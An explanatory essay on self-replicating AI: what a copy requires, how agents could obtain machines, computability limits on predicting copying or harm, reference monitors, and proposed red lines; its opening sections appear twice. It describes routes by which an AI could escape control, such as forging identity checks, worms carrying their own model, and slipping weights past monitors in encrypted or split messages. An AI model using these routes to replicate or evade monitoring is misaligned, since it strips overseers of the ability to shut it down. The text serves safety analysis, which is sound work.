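# Whether a self-reproducing AI can be ruled out, and whether containing replication is easier than ensuring an AI does no harm

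## What is a self-reproducing AI, and what would ruling one out mean?

A self-reproducing AI is an artificial intelligence system that can start working copies of itself on other machines without human help. This process is called *self-replication*, and a copy that then runs independently of the original is a *replica*. The subject belongs to AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause serious damage and how to prevent it.

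The practical worry is that such a system would be hard to switch off. An ordinary AI service runs on machines that its owner controls, so the owner can end it by shutting them down. Once copies run on other people's machines, whoever wants to stop the system must find and disable every copy at about the same time, since any survivor can start copying itself again. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a replicator built from small models may be slow, doubling its numbers over days. If each doubling takes three days and nothing interferes, one copy becomes about a thousand in a month. If defenders then destroy 99 per cent of them, the ten that remain can grow back to a thousand in about twenty days.

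Grey and Segerie (2025) conclude in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey, that the usual remedies, monitoring requests to a company's model and shutting down servers, would no longer work against a system that replicates reliably. A system that loses copies faster than it makes them dies out.

### From automata to "autonomous replication"

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complex as itself, and worked out on paper a design that could. It contained a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description for the offspring without interpreting it. Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's manuscript after his death and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies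 itself from one computer to the next, and it disrupted thousands of machines on the early internet. Language models added the prospect of a program that could work out for itself how to reach the next machine, or how to pay for it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, named this prospect "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). By their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. ARA is therefore broader than self-replication, which doesn't require the ability to earn money.

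### What a copy consists of

A present-day AI agent has three parts, and a working copy needs all of them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, list them as weights, harness and prompts. The *weights* are the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. On their own, they only turn text into more text. The *harness* is ordinary software that lets the model run commands and keep working towards a goal. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, the harness sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote down the action it chose, and the harness carried it out (by running a command, for example), added the result to the text, and repeated the process. The *prompts* are the instructions that supply the goal. Without them, the new copy does nothing until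 somebody gives it a task.

The weights make up nearly all of the data that must be copied. Air and colleagues worked with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model with 122 billion weights. Its file is about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight, and would take about sixteen minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. The receiving machine must have disk space for the file, software that can run it, electricity, and a network connection if the replica is to act beyond that machine. Most importantly, it needs processors with enough fast memory to hold the weights during use. This model needed two H100 graphics processors, data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together rent for five to eight dollars an hour. A smaller model, with 27 billion weights, ran on a single A100, an older chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

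These requirements are a good reason to doubt that replicas will soon spread across the internet. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would look suspicious, and one thinks the most powerful models currently need too much hardware to replicate at all. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors. But smaller models need less. Zhou and Freeman were interested in household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, and in their tests a model with only 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

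## What is a self-reproducing AI, and what would ruling one out mean?

A self-reproducing AI is an artificial intelligence system that can start working copies of itself on other machines without human help. This process is called *self-replication*, and a copy that runs independently of the original is called a *replica*. Self-replication is a topic in AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause serious damage and how people might prevent it.

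The practical worry is that such a system would be hard to switch off. An ordinary AI service runs on machines that its owner controls, so the owner can end it by shutting them down. Once copies run on other people's machines, whoever wants to stop the system must find and disable every copy at about the same time, because any survivor can start replicating again. Destroying almost all of them might set the system back only a few weeks. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, suggests that a replicator built from small models may be slow, doubling its numbers over days. If each doubling takes three days and nothing gets in the way, one copy becomes about a thousand in a month. If defenders then destroy 99 per cent of them, the remaining ten become a thousand again in about twenty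 days.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey, Grey and Segerie (2025) conclude that the usual remedies, monitoring requests to a company's model and shutting down servers, would no longer work against an AI that replicates reliably. If an AI loses copies faster than it makes them, it dies out.

### From automata to "autonomous replication"

The idea of a self-reproducing machine is about as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complex as itself, and worked out on paper a design that could. It contained a constructor, which follows a coded description to build whatever it specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description for the offspring without interpreting it. Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's manuscript after his death and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing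 Automata*. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it disrupted thousands of machines on the early internet. Language models added the prospect of a program that could work out for itself how to reach the next machine or pay for it. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, named this prospect "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They defined a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. ARA is therefore broader than self-replication, since a program could copy itself without being able to make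 money.

### What a copy consists of

A present-day AI agent has three parts, and a working copy needs all of them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, list them as weights, harness and prompts. The *weights* are the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model. Anyone who has the file can run the model, but by itself the model only produces text from text. The *harness* is ordinary software that lets the model run commands and keep working towards a goal. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, the harness sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model wrote down its choice. The harness then carried out that action, for example by running a command, and added the result to the text before the cycle repeated. The *prompts* are the instructions that supply the goal, and without them a new copy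 does nothing until somebody gives it a task.

Nearly all the data to be copied is in the weights. Air and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model with 122 billion weights. Its file takes up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight, and would take about sixteen minutes to move over a connection of one gigabit per second. The receiving machine must have disk space for the file, software that can run it, electricity, and a network connection if the replica is to act beyond that machine. Above all, it needs processors with enough fast memory to hold the weights. For this model, that meant two H100 graphics processors, data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at a rental price of five to eight dollars an hour. A smaller model, with 27 billion weights, ran on a single A100, an older chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

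These requirements are a good reason to doubt that replicas will soon overrun the internet. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would look suspicious, and one thinks the most powerful models need too much hardware to replicate at all for now. Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable processors. But smaller models require less, so although they are worse than large models at getting into machines, they can run on far more of them. Zhou and Freeman considered household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, and in their tests a model with only 9 billion weights set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware.

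An AI can get a machine for its replica by renting one or breaking into one. For renting, the tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) include signing up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, and forging a selfie and a matching identity photograph to get past a customer check. For breaking in, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that runs its language model on the machines it has compromised, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra.

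### Four things that are not self-replication

Developers start more copies of their models whenever demand rises. Agents can do something similar. One agent in the METR tests could hand parts of a job to new subagents, each starting with a fresh memory. None of these subagents was independent, because each relied on a model running on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could have ended them all by refusing their requests.

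Replication is also different from *exfiltration*, which means moving a model's weights out of the machines where its owner keeps them, whether a human or the AI itself does it. Stolen weights do nothing until someone or something runs them, and replication does not always require theft. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded, the agent noticed that the weights were on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and downloaded them from there. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from a developer's control out of their definition of ARA because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful after a leak.

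Prompts can also spread. Many chatbots look up stored documents and add them to the text that the model reads. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi exploited this with a malicious passage of text that caused each application to pass it on to others. Air and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate threat, since only the text is copied and not the model. An *AI worm*, as the term is used here, is a program that spreads from machine to machine and uses an AI model to work out how. If it carries the model with it, as the worm of Guan and colleagues does, it is self-replicating in the full sense. If it relies on a company's model instead, the company can cut off its access.

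*Self-modification* is the hardest of the four to distinguish from copying. It means an AI system changing its own weights, code or instructions, or building its successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, as AI systems building, testing and improving themselves. A partial version is already routine. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase as of May 2026. Claude is therefore helping to build its successor, which doesn't require it to copy itself. A worm can also copy the same file a thousand times without altering any weights. ARA includes both copying and self-modification, and the combination is worse than either alone because a safeguard that depends on how the original behaves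 may not survive in an altered copy.

### Who holds the weights, and whether the system tries

The difficulty of replication depends a good deal on who already has the model's weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download; a closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests. Closed models cannot ordinarily transmit their own weights, so when Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, they had them install Qwen's weights on the target machine. Those models were therefore copying a different model rather than themselves. For a closed model to replicate itself, its weights must first be exfiltrated. An open-weight model does not face that barrier, and it can run without a company handling its requests. A commercial provider can refuse requests or limit their rate, but Guan and colleagues note that these controls do not affect a worm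 that brings its own model.

A second distinction is between *capability*, which is whether a system can do something if it tries, and *propensity*, which is whether it tries. Most tests of replication measure capability, sometimes by overriding the model's replies. When a model in the METR tests replied that it could not complete a task, the human overseer replaced the reply with a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue. In one run, an attempt to steal a student's password by email, the overseer did this for about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. This procedure is sound for finding out what an agent can do, but it does not show what the agent would have done unprompted.

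A low propensity to self-replicate offers limited protection, because a person can instruct the AI to copy itself, as a criminal who wants a worm to spread would. Air and colleagues add that fine-tuning, a short course of further training, can undo the safety training of an open-weight model. An AI's reluctance to copy itself therefore protects most when a closed model is acting on its own initiative and its developer still controls its training.

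### Containment and benign behaviour

The two broad strategies against a self-reproducing AI are to stop it from spreading and to make sure it behaves well wherever it runs. They correspond roughly to a division the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more intelligent than any human. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his scheme. *Capability control* limits what the AI can do. Its methods are boxing (confining the system physically, or restricting the information that passes in and out), stunting (giving it inferior hardware or data), tripwires (which shut it down if it becomes too dangerous), and incentives (rewards that humans control). *Motivation selection* shapes the AI's aims. Its makers might program ethical principles into it, teach it to stay within certain constraints, give it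 a procedure for choosing better moral rules, or add AI to something already benign, such as a human brain.

*Containment* here means limits on where an AI can run, what it can send out and whether it can be copied, whatever its goals are. It is a form of capability control, mostly boxing and tripwires. *Benign behaviour* means that the AI does no serious harm even where nothing would stop it, which is the aim of motivation selection. Alfonseca and colleagues instead call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Unlike the limits described above, this kind of containment depends on a judgement about harm.

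Bostrom found weaknesses both in containing an AI and in relying on its motives. Complete isolation removes most of the AI's usefulness, and even a narrow channel of communication leaves some risk. An AI told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run computer simulations of happy thoughts, which would satisfy the instruction as written. So an escape is a failure of containment even if the system then behaves well, and a system that never escapes can still fail to be benign by doing harm.

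The correspondence with Bostrom's classes is only rough. A developer who trains a model never to copy itself is trying to prevent copying through motivation selection, and the protection lasts only as long as the effects of the training do. Preventing copies is therefore not quite the same as containing an AI. A comparison between copying and harm has to account for the AI's dispositions in both cases.

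### Four senses of "ruled out"

Whether anyone can rule out a self-reproducing AI depends on what counts as ruling one out. Later sections cover four possible criteria one by one.

The strongest way to rule out a self-reproducing AI would be to show that one is impossible in principle, like a perpetual motion machine. Ordinary computer worms already copy themselves, so such an argument would have to identify something about AI that prevents it from doing the same.

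A more modest aim is to prove that a particular AI, together with the machines it runs on, will never produce a replica. Computability theory limits what any general procedure can decide about arbitrary programs, but a proof may still be possible for one program designed to allow it. Testing is a weaker substitute. Kinniment and colleagues found that their four agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, all of them easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but warned that these results could not rule out ARA in near-future agents. The same model might become a much more capable agent with fine-tuning or a better harness.

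An engineer would offer prevention by physical or technical means. The system would be able to copy itself, but its surroundings would give it no opportunity to do so. Such prevention is a matter of degree, since it works against some attackers and for some length of time, and it needs upkeep.

Finally, a law, a treaty or a company's policy can forbid self-replication. The strictest form is a *red line*, which forbids a kind of AI behaviour whatever its purpose. The Asilomar principles of 2017 are milder and call for strict safety and control measures. Self-replication remains possible under a prohibition, which relies on people to comply or on others to punish those who do not. A prohibition can influence the developer who builds a replicator and the criminal who releases one, but it has much less effect on replicas already running on machines whose owners do not know they are there.

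## Can mathematics rule out self-copying programs?

The most complete way to rule out a self-reproducing AI would be to prove that no program can copy itself. Nobody will find that proof, because a single line of code is a counterexample. In the programming language Python, the line is

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

and running it prints the same line again, character for character. Programmers call a program like this a *quine*, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. It takes no input, and its whole output is its own text.

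The line has two commands. The first stores a template for the whole line under the name `s`, with a gap, written `%r`, where the template itself belongs. The second, `print(s % s)`, fills the gap in `s` with `s` and prints the result. Python adds quotation marks to whatever goes into a `%r` gap and shortens `%%` to `%`, so the output matches the original exactly. The program never opens its own file. It uses one text twice, as a pattern to follow and as material to insert unchanged. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine used its coded description in the same two ways.

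### Every general-purpose language allows self-copying

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem, now called the *second recursion theorem*, which implies that a machine can copy itself. This result, like the existence of quines, contradicts a common intuition. *The Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, explains that a machine seems to need more complexity than whatever it builds, and no machine is more complex than itself. Kleene's theorem concerns Turing machines, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. Turing machines can compute whatever ordinary programs can, so "program" here refers to both.

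*Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) gives this form of the theorem: for any program A that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some data w, there is a program R that, given only w, does whatever A would do with R's own text and w. In symbols, R(w) = A(R, w).

The proof is short. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and produces the text of a new program with two steps:

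1. Run M on M's own text, and call the result r.
2. Run A on r and w.

Running F on its own text produces a program, R. R's first step repeats that computation, so its result r is the text of R. The second step then runs A on R's own text and w, as the theorem requires. Kleene's original proof took two lines. Moschovakis (2010) relates in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that when students asked Kleene how he had found it, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with one of the assumptions.

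What R does depends on A. If A prints the program text it receives, R is a quine. If A sends that text to another computer and starts it there, R is a replicator, provided that some computer will accept and run the text. A can also do useful work while making copies, so a program's usefulness is no evidence that it doesn't replicate. Fenner notes that the theorem holds for C, Java, Python, Lisp and every other general-purpose language, and mentions a self-reproducing C program only 80 characters long. A language designer could exclude such programs only by giving up general-purpose computing.

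Kleene's theorem guarantees that some programs can obtain their own text, but not that every program can. A language model is one particular program, and nothing in the proof gives it access to its own weights. If its harness cannot open the file that holds them, the model has no obvious way to write them out. An agent that can open the file can copy it with an ordinary command, without relying on the theorem. Self-copying is therefore possible in principle, but this leaves open whether anyone can tell in advance which programs will do it.

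### The halting problem

The basic result about predicting programs concerns a simpler question, the *halting problem*, which is to tell from a program's text and its input whether it will finish or run for ever. Running the program settles this only if it stops, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem stops only if it finds one. Proving that it never stops amounts to proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

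Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently showed in 1936 that no general method exists for deciding whether a program halts. Kleene's recursion theorem makes the proof easy. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer, "halts" or "runs for ever", for any program. By the theorem, there is a program R that obtains its own text, runs H on it and does the opposite of H's answer. If the answer is "halts", R loops for ever; if it is "runs for ever", R stops. H is wrong about R either way, so H cannot exist. Fenner uses the same argument for a closely related problem, whether a machine will accept its input.

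A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if some algorithm finishes with the correct answer in every case, and *undecidable* otherwise. The halting problem is undecidable. To prove that another problem is also undecidable, it is enough to show that solving that problem would also solve the halting problem.

### The same proof covers harm and copying

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this method to harm. Suppose there were an algorithm, Harm, that could tell for every program and every input whether running the program would harm humans. Take any program T with input I, and build a new program around it:

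`HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I; then run HarmHumans`

HarmHumans is a routine that always does harm and finishes in finite time. T runs in isolation and can't affect the outside world, so only the second step can do harm. HaltHarm reaches that step only if T halts on I, so it harms humans exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who had the algorithm Harm could therefore use it to solve the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, so Harm does not exist.

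The proof doesn't depend on any definition of harm. It needs only one routine that everyone agrees is harmful, and a harmless wait before that routine runs. Defining harm is a further difficulty. The 2021 journal version also generously assumes that the AI is already in a perfect box and that experts are testing it to decide whether to let it out. The theorem shows that the experts have no general method for deciding that release would be safe. It does not show that the box must fail, despite the paper's title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

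Copying can take the place of harm with almost no change. Let CopySelf be a routine that obtains the program's own text, as Kleene's theorem allows, and starts it on another machine. Then build

`HaltCopy(T, I): run T on I; then run CopySelf`

T runs in isolation and cannot start anything elsewhere, so HaltCopy replicates exactly when T halts on I. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will replicate, because such an algorithm would again solve the halting problem.

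In the 1980s, Fred Cohen similarly concluded that no detector can correctly decide whether any given program is a computer virus. His *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* defined a virus as a program that infects others by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. For any detector, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then infects other programs if the verdict is "not a virus" and does nothing if it is "virus", so the detector would be wrong either way. Because Cohen's definition allows the copy to differ from the original, the result also covers replicators that modify themselves as they spread.

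Antivirus software is still useful. It recognises known viruses and suspicious behaviour, but it misses some infections and raises some false alarms. Restricting a system can stop a virus without identifying it, and Cohen concluded that guaranteed protection would have to come from such restrictions: less sharing between users, limits on how far information can travel, or computers that cannot run arbitrary programs.

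### Which traits of a machine are undecidable?

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers a whole class of such problems. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues list several examples, including whether a program accepts exactly one password and whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs.

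In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) examines how much of AI safety falls under the theorem. Fox calls a trait *semantic* if it depends only on what a machine computes, and *syntactic* if it also depends on how the machine computes it. Every semantic trait is undecidable unless all machines or none have it. Some syntactic traits are easy to decide. For example, one can check whether a Turing machine has seven states by counting them. Other syntactic traits are undecidable, such as the trait of beginning with a comment and halting on every input. This trait is syntactic because deleting the comment removes it without changing the computation, but deciding it is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input.

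On these grounds Fox disputes the claim that containment is undecidable. Under Fox's definition, a contained machine must not leak secrets through its output or through the way it computes. Two machines might give identical answers even though one of them wrote a secret into memory and then erased it, and anyone watching the memory could have read the secret. Containment in this sense is syntactic, so Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable. Fox suspects that it is undecidable anyway, partly because a machine that handles no secrets might still persuade someone to reprogram it. The objection is sound with respect to Rice's theorem, but it does not refute the HaltHarm proof, which relies directly on the halting problem.

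Self-copying is syntactic too, as the quine at the start of this section illustrates. If someone adds a comment to the end of that line, the new program still prints the old line. It computes the same thing, but it is no longer a quine because it doesn't print its own text. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to printing one's own text, while it does apply to harm if harm depends only on a machine's outputs. HaltCopy removes any advantage this might give copying.

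A time limit makes both problems decidable. Running a program in isolation on a given input for a million steps shows whether it copies itself within that limit. The same method shows whether it reaches HarmHumans by then.

For arbitrary programs, then, computability theory gives no reason to think that copying is easier to rule out than harm. It also gives no reason to stop trying to rule out either. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to human survival, says that the undecidability argument does not prevent practical work on the safety of future systems.

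### Proofs about particular programs

An undecidability result rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't stop people from proving things about one program or a well-chosen family of programs. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, but grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is easy to verify from its source code. Yampolskiy's pessimism is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

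A better test is a family of programs that is small but hard to predict. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that, among all halting machines with the same number of states, leaves the most symbols on a blank tape. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016, about 40 machines with five working states were believed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The longest-running five-state machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem is still undecidable, but mathematicians solved this part of it by working through the hard cases one at a time.

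A checker can also avoid all dangerous mistakes if it is allowed to reject programs it cannot classify. Suppose it approves a program only after finding a proof that the program never sends anything, and rejects everything else. It will never approve a program that sends something, though it will reject many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case some small error rate must remain when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a checker that has to classify every program, but all of its errors can be unnecessary rejections.

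Engineers already prove properties of restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems. Alfonseca and colleagues think these methods cannot extend to a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. Fox, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, replies in effect that developers choose what to build, so they could build something they can analyse instead of having to analyse an arbitrary machine. Fox concedes that current practice is moving away from such systems, since nobody understands in detail how the largest neural networks work.

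Copying seems easier to rule out than harm when an agent's harness permits only a short list of commands, none of which can transmit data or start a program elsewhere. A proof about the harness and the machine it runs on can then show that no text from the model will lead to a copy. The proof need not involve the model's billions of weights, because it holds for every text the model could produce. It does have to assume that the hardware works as specified and that no person carries the weights out.

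A proof about the harness cannot show in the same way that the system is harmless, because the model's text can harm its readers, for instance through bad medical advice or a persuasive lie. To rule out such harm, the proof would have to cover both what the model writes and how readers act on it. Proposals for provably safe AI face this difficulty if they promise more than containment.

The finite memory of real computers helps less in practice than in principle. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but a computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2^*n* possible states. If it receives no outside input and is still running after 2^*n* steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, and so are copying and harm if each corresponds to reaching some known state. But one kilobyte of memory allows 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits,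 and no computer could work through them all. This practical obstacle is the same for copying as for harm. A machine on the internet also receives new input all the time, so an analyst would have to consider more than its own memory.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues propose to avoid the problem of unpredictable halting by building only AI systems that are certain to halt, meaning that they reach a final state after finitely many steps. They accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. They would instead assemble systems from a finite set of operations that developers have already proved acceptable, so that good behaviour follows from the architecture and nobody has to test for it afterwards.

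The halting requirement is easy to meet. A developer can add a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps, and language model services already limit the length of each answer. The HaltHarm and HaltCopy proofs then no longer apply, because they work only if T may run for an unlimited time.

A program that halts can still copy itself. The quine above halts in a fraction of a second. A replicator can start a copy of itself on another machine and then stop, and if each copy does the same, the chain may never end even though every program in it halts. A useful limit would have to cover the descendants as well, for example by giving each copy a smaller allowance of steps than its parent had, and something outside the program would have to enforce it. Halting does not prevent harm either, since a program can do great damage in a short time, and HarmHumans by definition takes only a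 finite time.

Prediction remains hard even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run T for at most *n* steps, copy itself if T has halted by then, and stop. This program halts on every input, but some input makes it copy itself if and only if T eventually halts. Whether such an input exists is therefore undecidable, and the same is true if the program does something harmful instead of copying itself. Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable, because every input could be tested. But a prompt of a thousand words or word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5000 forms, which is too many to test.

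The harder part of the proposal is therefore choosing which operations to approve. To contain the AI, the builders could leave out every operation that transmits data. To ensure it does no harm, they would need operations that remain harmless in every combination and situation, which requires an exact definition of "harmless". Melo and colleagues treat that definition as a separate problem.

### Blocking an action without predicting it

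People can keep a program from doing something without knowing whether it would have tried. They can run it under a monitor, software that checks each step and stops the program just before a forbidden one. Firewalls work this way, as does much of the security in an operating system. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor could possibly enforce. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but it does not predict later steps or analyse the program's text.

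One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the state "no file read", in which the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to "file read", and from then on it terminates the program if the program tries to send a message, but permits everything else.

A monitor of this type can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. P(σ) means that a run σ obeys the rule.

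- The rule must judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that the program might have had.
- No later step may repair a breach: if P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then it is false for every continuation of τ.
- A breach must appear after finitely many steps: if P(σ) is false, then P is already false for some finite opening part of σ.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions *safety properties*. Roughly, they require that some bad thing never happens. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property unless it includes a deadline, because without one, the answer may still come no matter how long a request has waited.

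"Send nothing out" is a safety property of the simplest kind. A machine exchanges data with the outside through a few known points, such as its network connection, and the monitor can recognise and block an attempt to send data there. In HaltCopy, T can run for any length of time, and if it halts, the monitor blocks the attempt to send the copy. This doesn't require solving the halting problem, because nobody has to know beforehand whether the attempt will come.

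Taken literally, HaltHarm could be stopped just as easily, by a monitor that blocks the step named HarmHumans. But real programs have no such step, and the same action can be harmless or deadly depending on the circumstances. A routine command to open a valve may flood a factory on another day. Software that an AI writes may contain a flaw that causes an accident two years after the monitor let the file through. "No one ever comes to harm" is a safety property if the record includes everything that happens in the world, but Schneider points out that not every safety property has a monitor that can enforce it. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can at best observe the consequences of an AI's output, and by then it is too late to prevent them.

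Containment's advantage shrinks as the rule becomes more precise. "Send nothing out" is much stricter than "send no copy of yourself", and a monitor that lets some messages through has to determine what they contain. A program could encrypt its weights or spread them over thousands of innocent-looking messages. Schneider explains why no monitor can enforce the narrower rule exactly. Whether a message carries information about a secret depends on whether the message would have been different if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which blocks all leaks and some harmless messages as well. The strictest rule would forbid the program to run at all, which would also prevent it from doing any harm.

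Copying remains easier to contain than harm only if some rule blocks it and still leaves the AI useful. A limit on the total amount of data a machine may send could be such a rule. It is a safety property, and a monitor needs only a counter to enforce it. A limit of one gigabyte would allow a very large number of written answers but is far too small for the 119 gigabytes of Qwen's weights. Such a limit can't rule out harm, because a single sentence of bad advice can kill someone.

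According to the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, such a monitor must control every route out of the machine, and the program must be unable to tamper with it. The monitor is a small, fixed piece of software, so people have a much better chance of verifying it than of verifying a large neural network. The size limit also assumes that the weights are available only inside the machine. If the model is open-weight, the AI may need to send only a short instruction to download the public file and run it, which a one-gigabyte limit would allow.

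## Why is copying judged easier to prevent than harm?

Computability theory gives no reason to think that copying is easier to prevent than harm, so that view needs other grounds. The best known come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, given for a United States Senate forum on guarding against disastrous AI in December 2023, Russell (2023) argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He acknowledged that "safe" is too general and too poorly defined to serve as a requirement, so he proposed that regulators at least demand proof that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things. His list of these began with self-replication and breaking into other computers.

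### Copying can be defined

Russell said in an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that an aircraft is safe, roughly speaking, if it touches the ground only when somebody wants it to. Safety has no such short definition for today's general-purpose AI systems, because people can use them in countless ways, each with its own possible damage. At a conference in Hong Kong, Russell therefore concluded that nobody can easily write down what safety means, but people can write down some things they definitely don't want a system to do (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). The first example was replicating "without permission".

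The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with eight other members of one of the forum's expert councils, gives three criteria for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. A breach should be a severe harm that societies plainly find unacceptable. The rule should apply equally across contexts, countries and times. The article adds that compliance should be difficult, since a rule that a simple output filter could satisfy would not give developers a reason to improve their engineering.

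Self-replication is the first of the article's nine possible red lines, and it seems to meet the first criterion better than several of the others. The article concedes that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation has grey areas, and countries disagree about what counts as discrimination. By contrast, an engineer can check whether two machines hold the same weights by comparing the files, and a second engineer will get the same answer.

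It is unclear whether a ban on replication would cover copying that someone has permitted. Russell spoke in Hong Kong of replication without permission. The World Economic Forum article refers both to "unauthorized self-replication" and to systems that "autonomously create copies of themselves". An agent whose owner tells it to install itself on a second server has permission, but it could still make the copy autonomously, which would break a rule against autonomous copying but not one against unauthorized copying. The article also defines an unacceptable AI behaviour as one that a system must avoid even when a person asks for it, which would forbid the installation.

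Such a strict rule would get in the way of ordinary work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, that do safety research by training other models. Each agent wrote a training program, ran it on a data-centre processor and sent the resulting weights to a separate evaluator, which loaded and tested them. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model from the same company. An alarm triggered whenever an agent sent weights elsewhere to be run would have gone off constantly, even though the agents were doing what people had asked them to do. The weights files would not show that people had requested the work.

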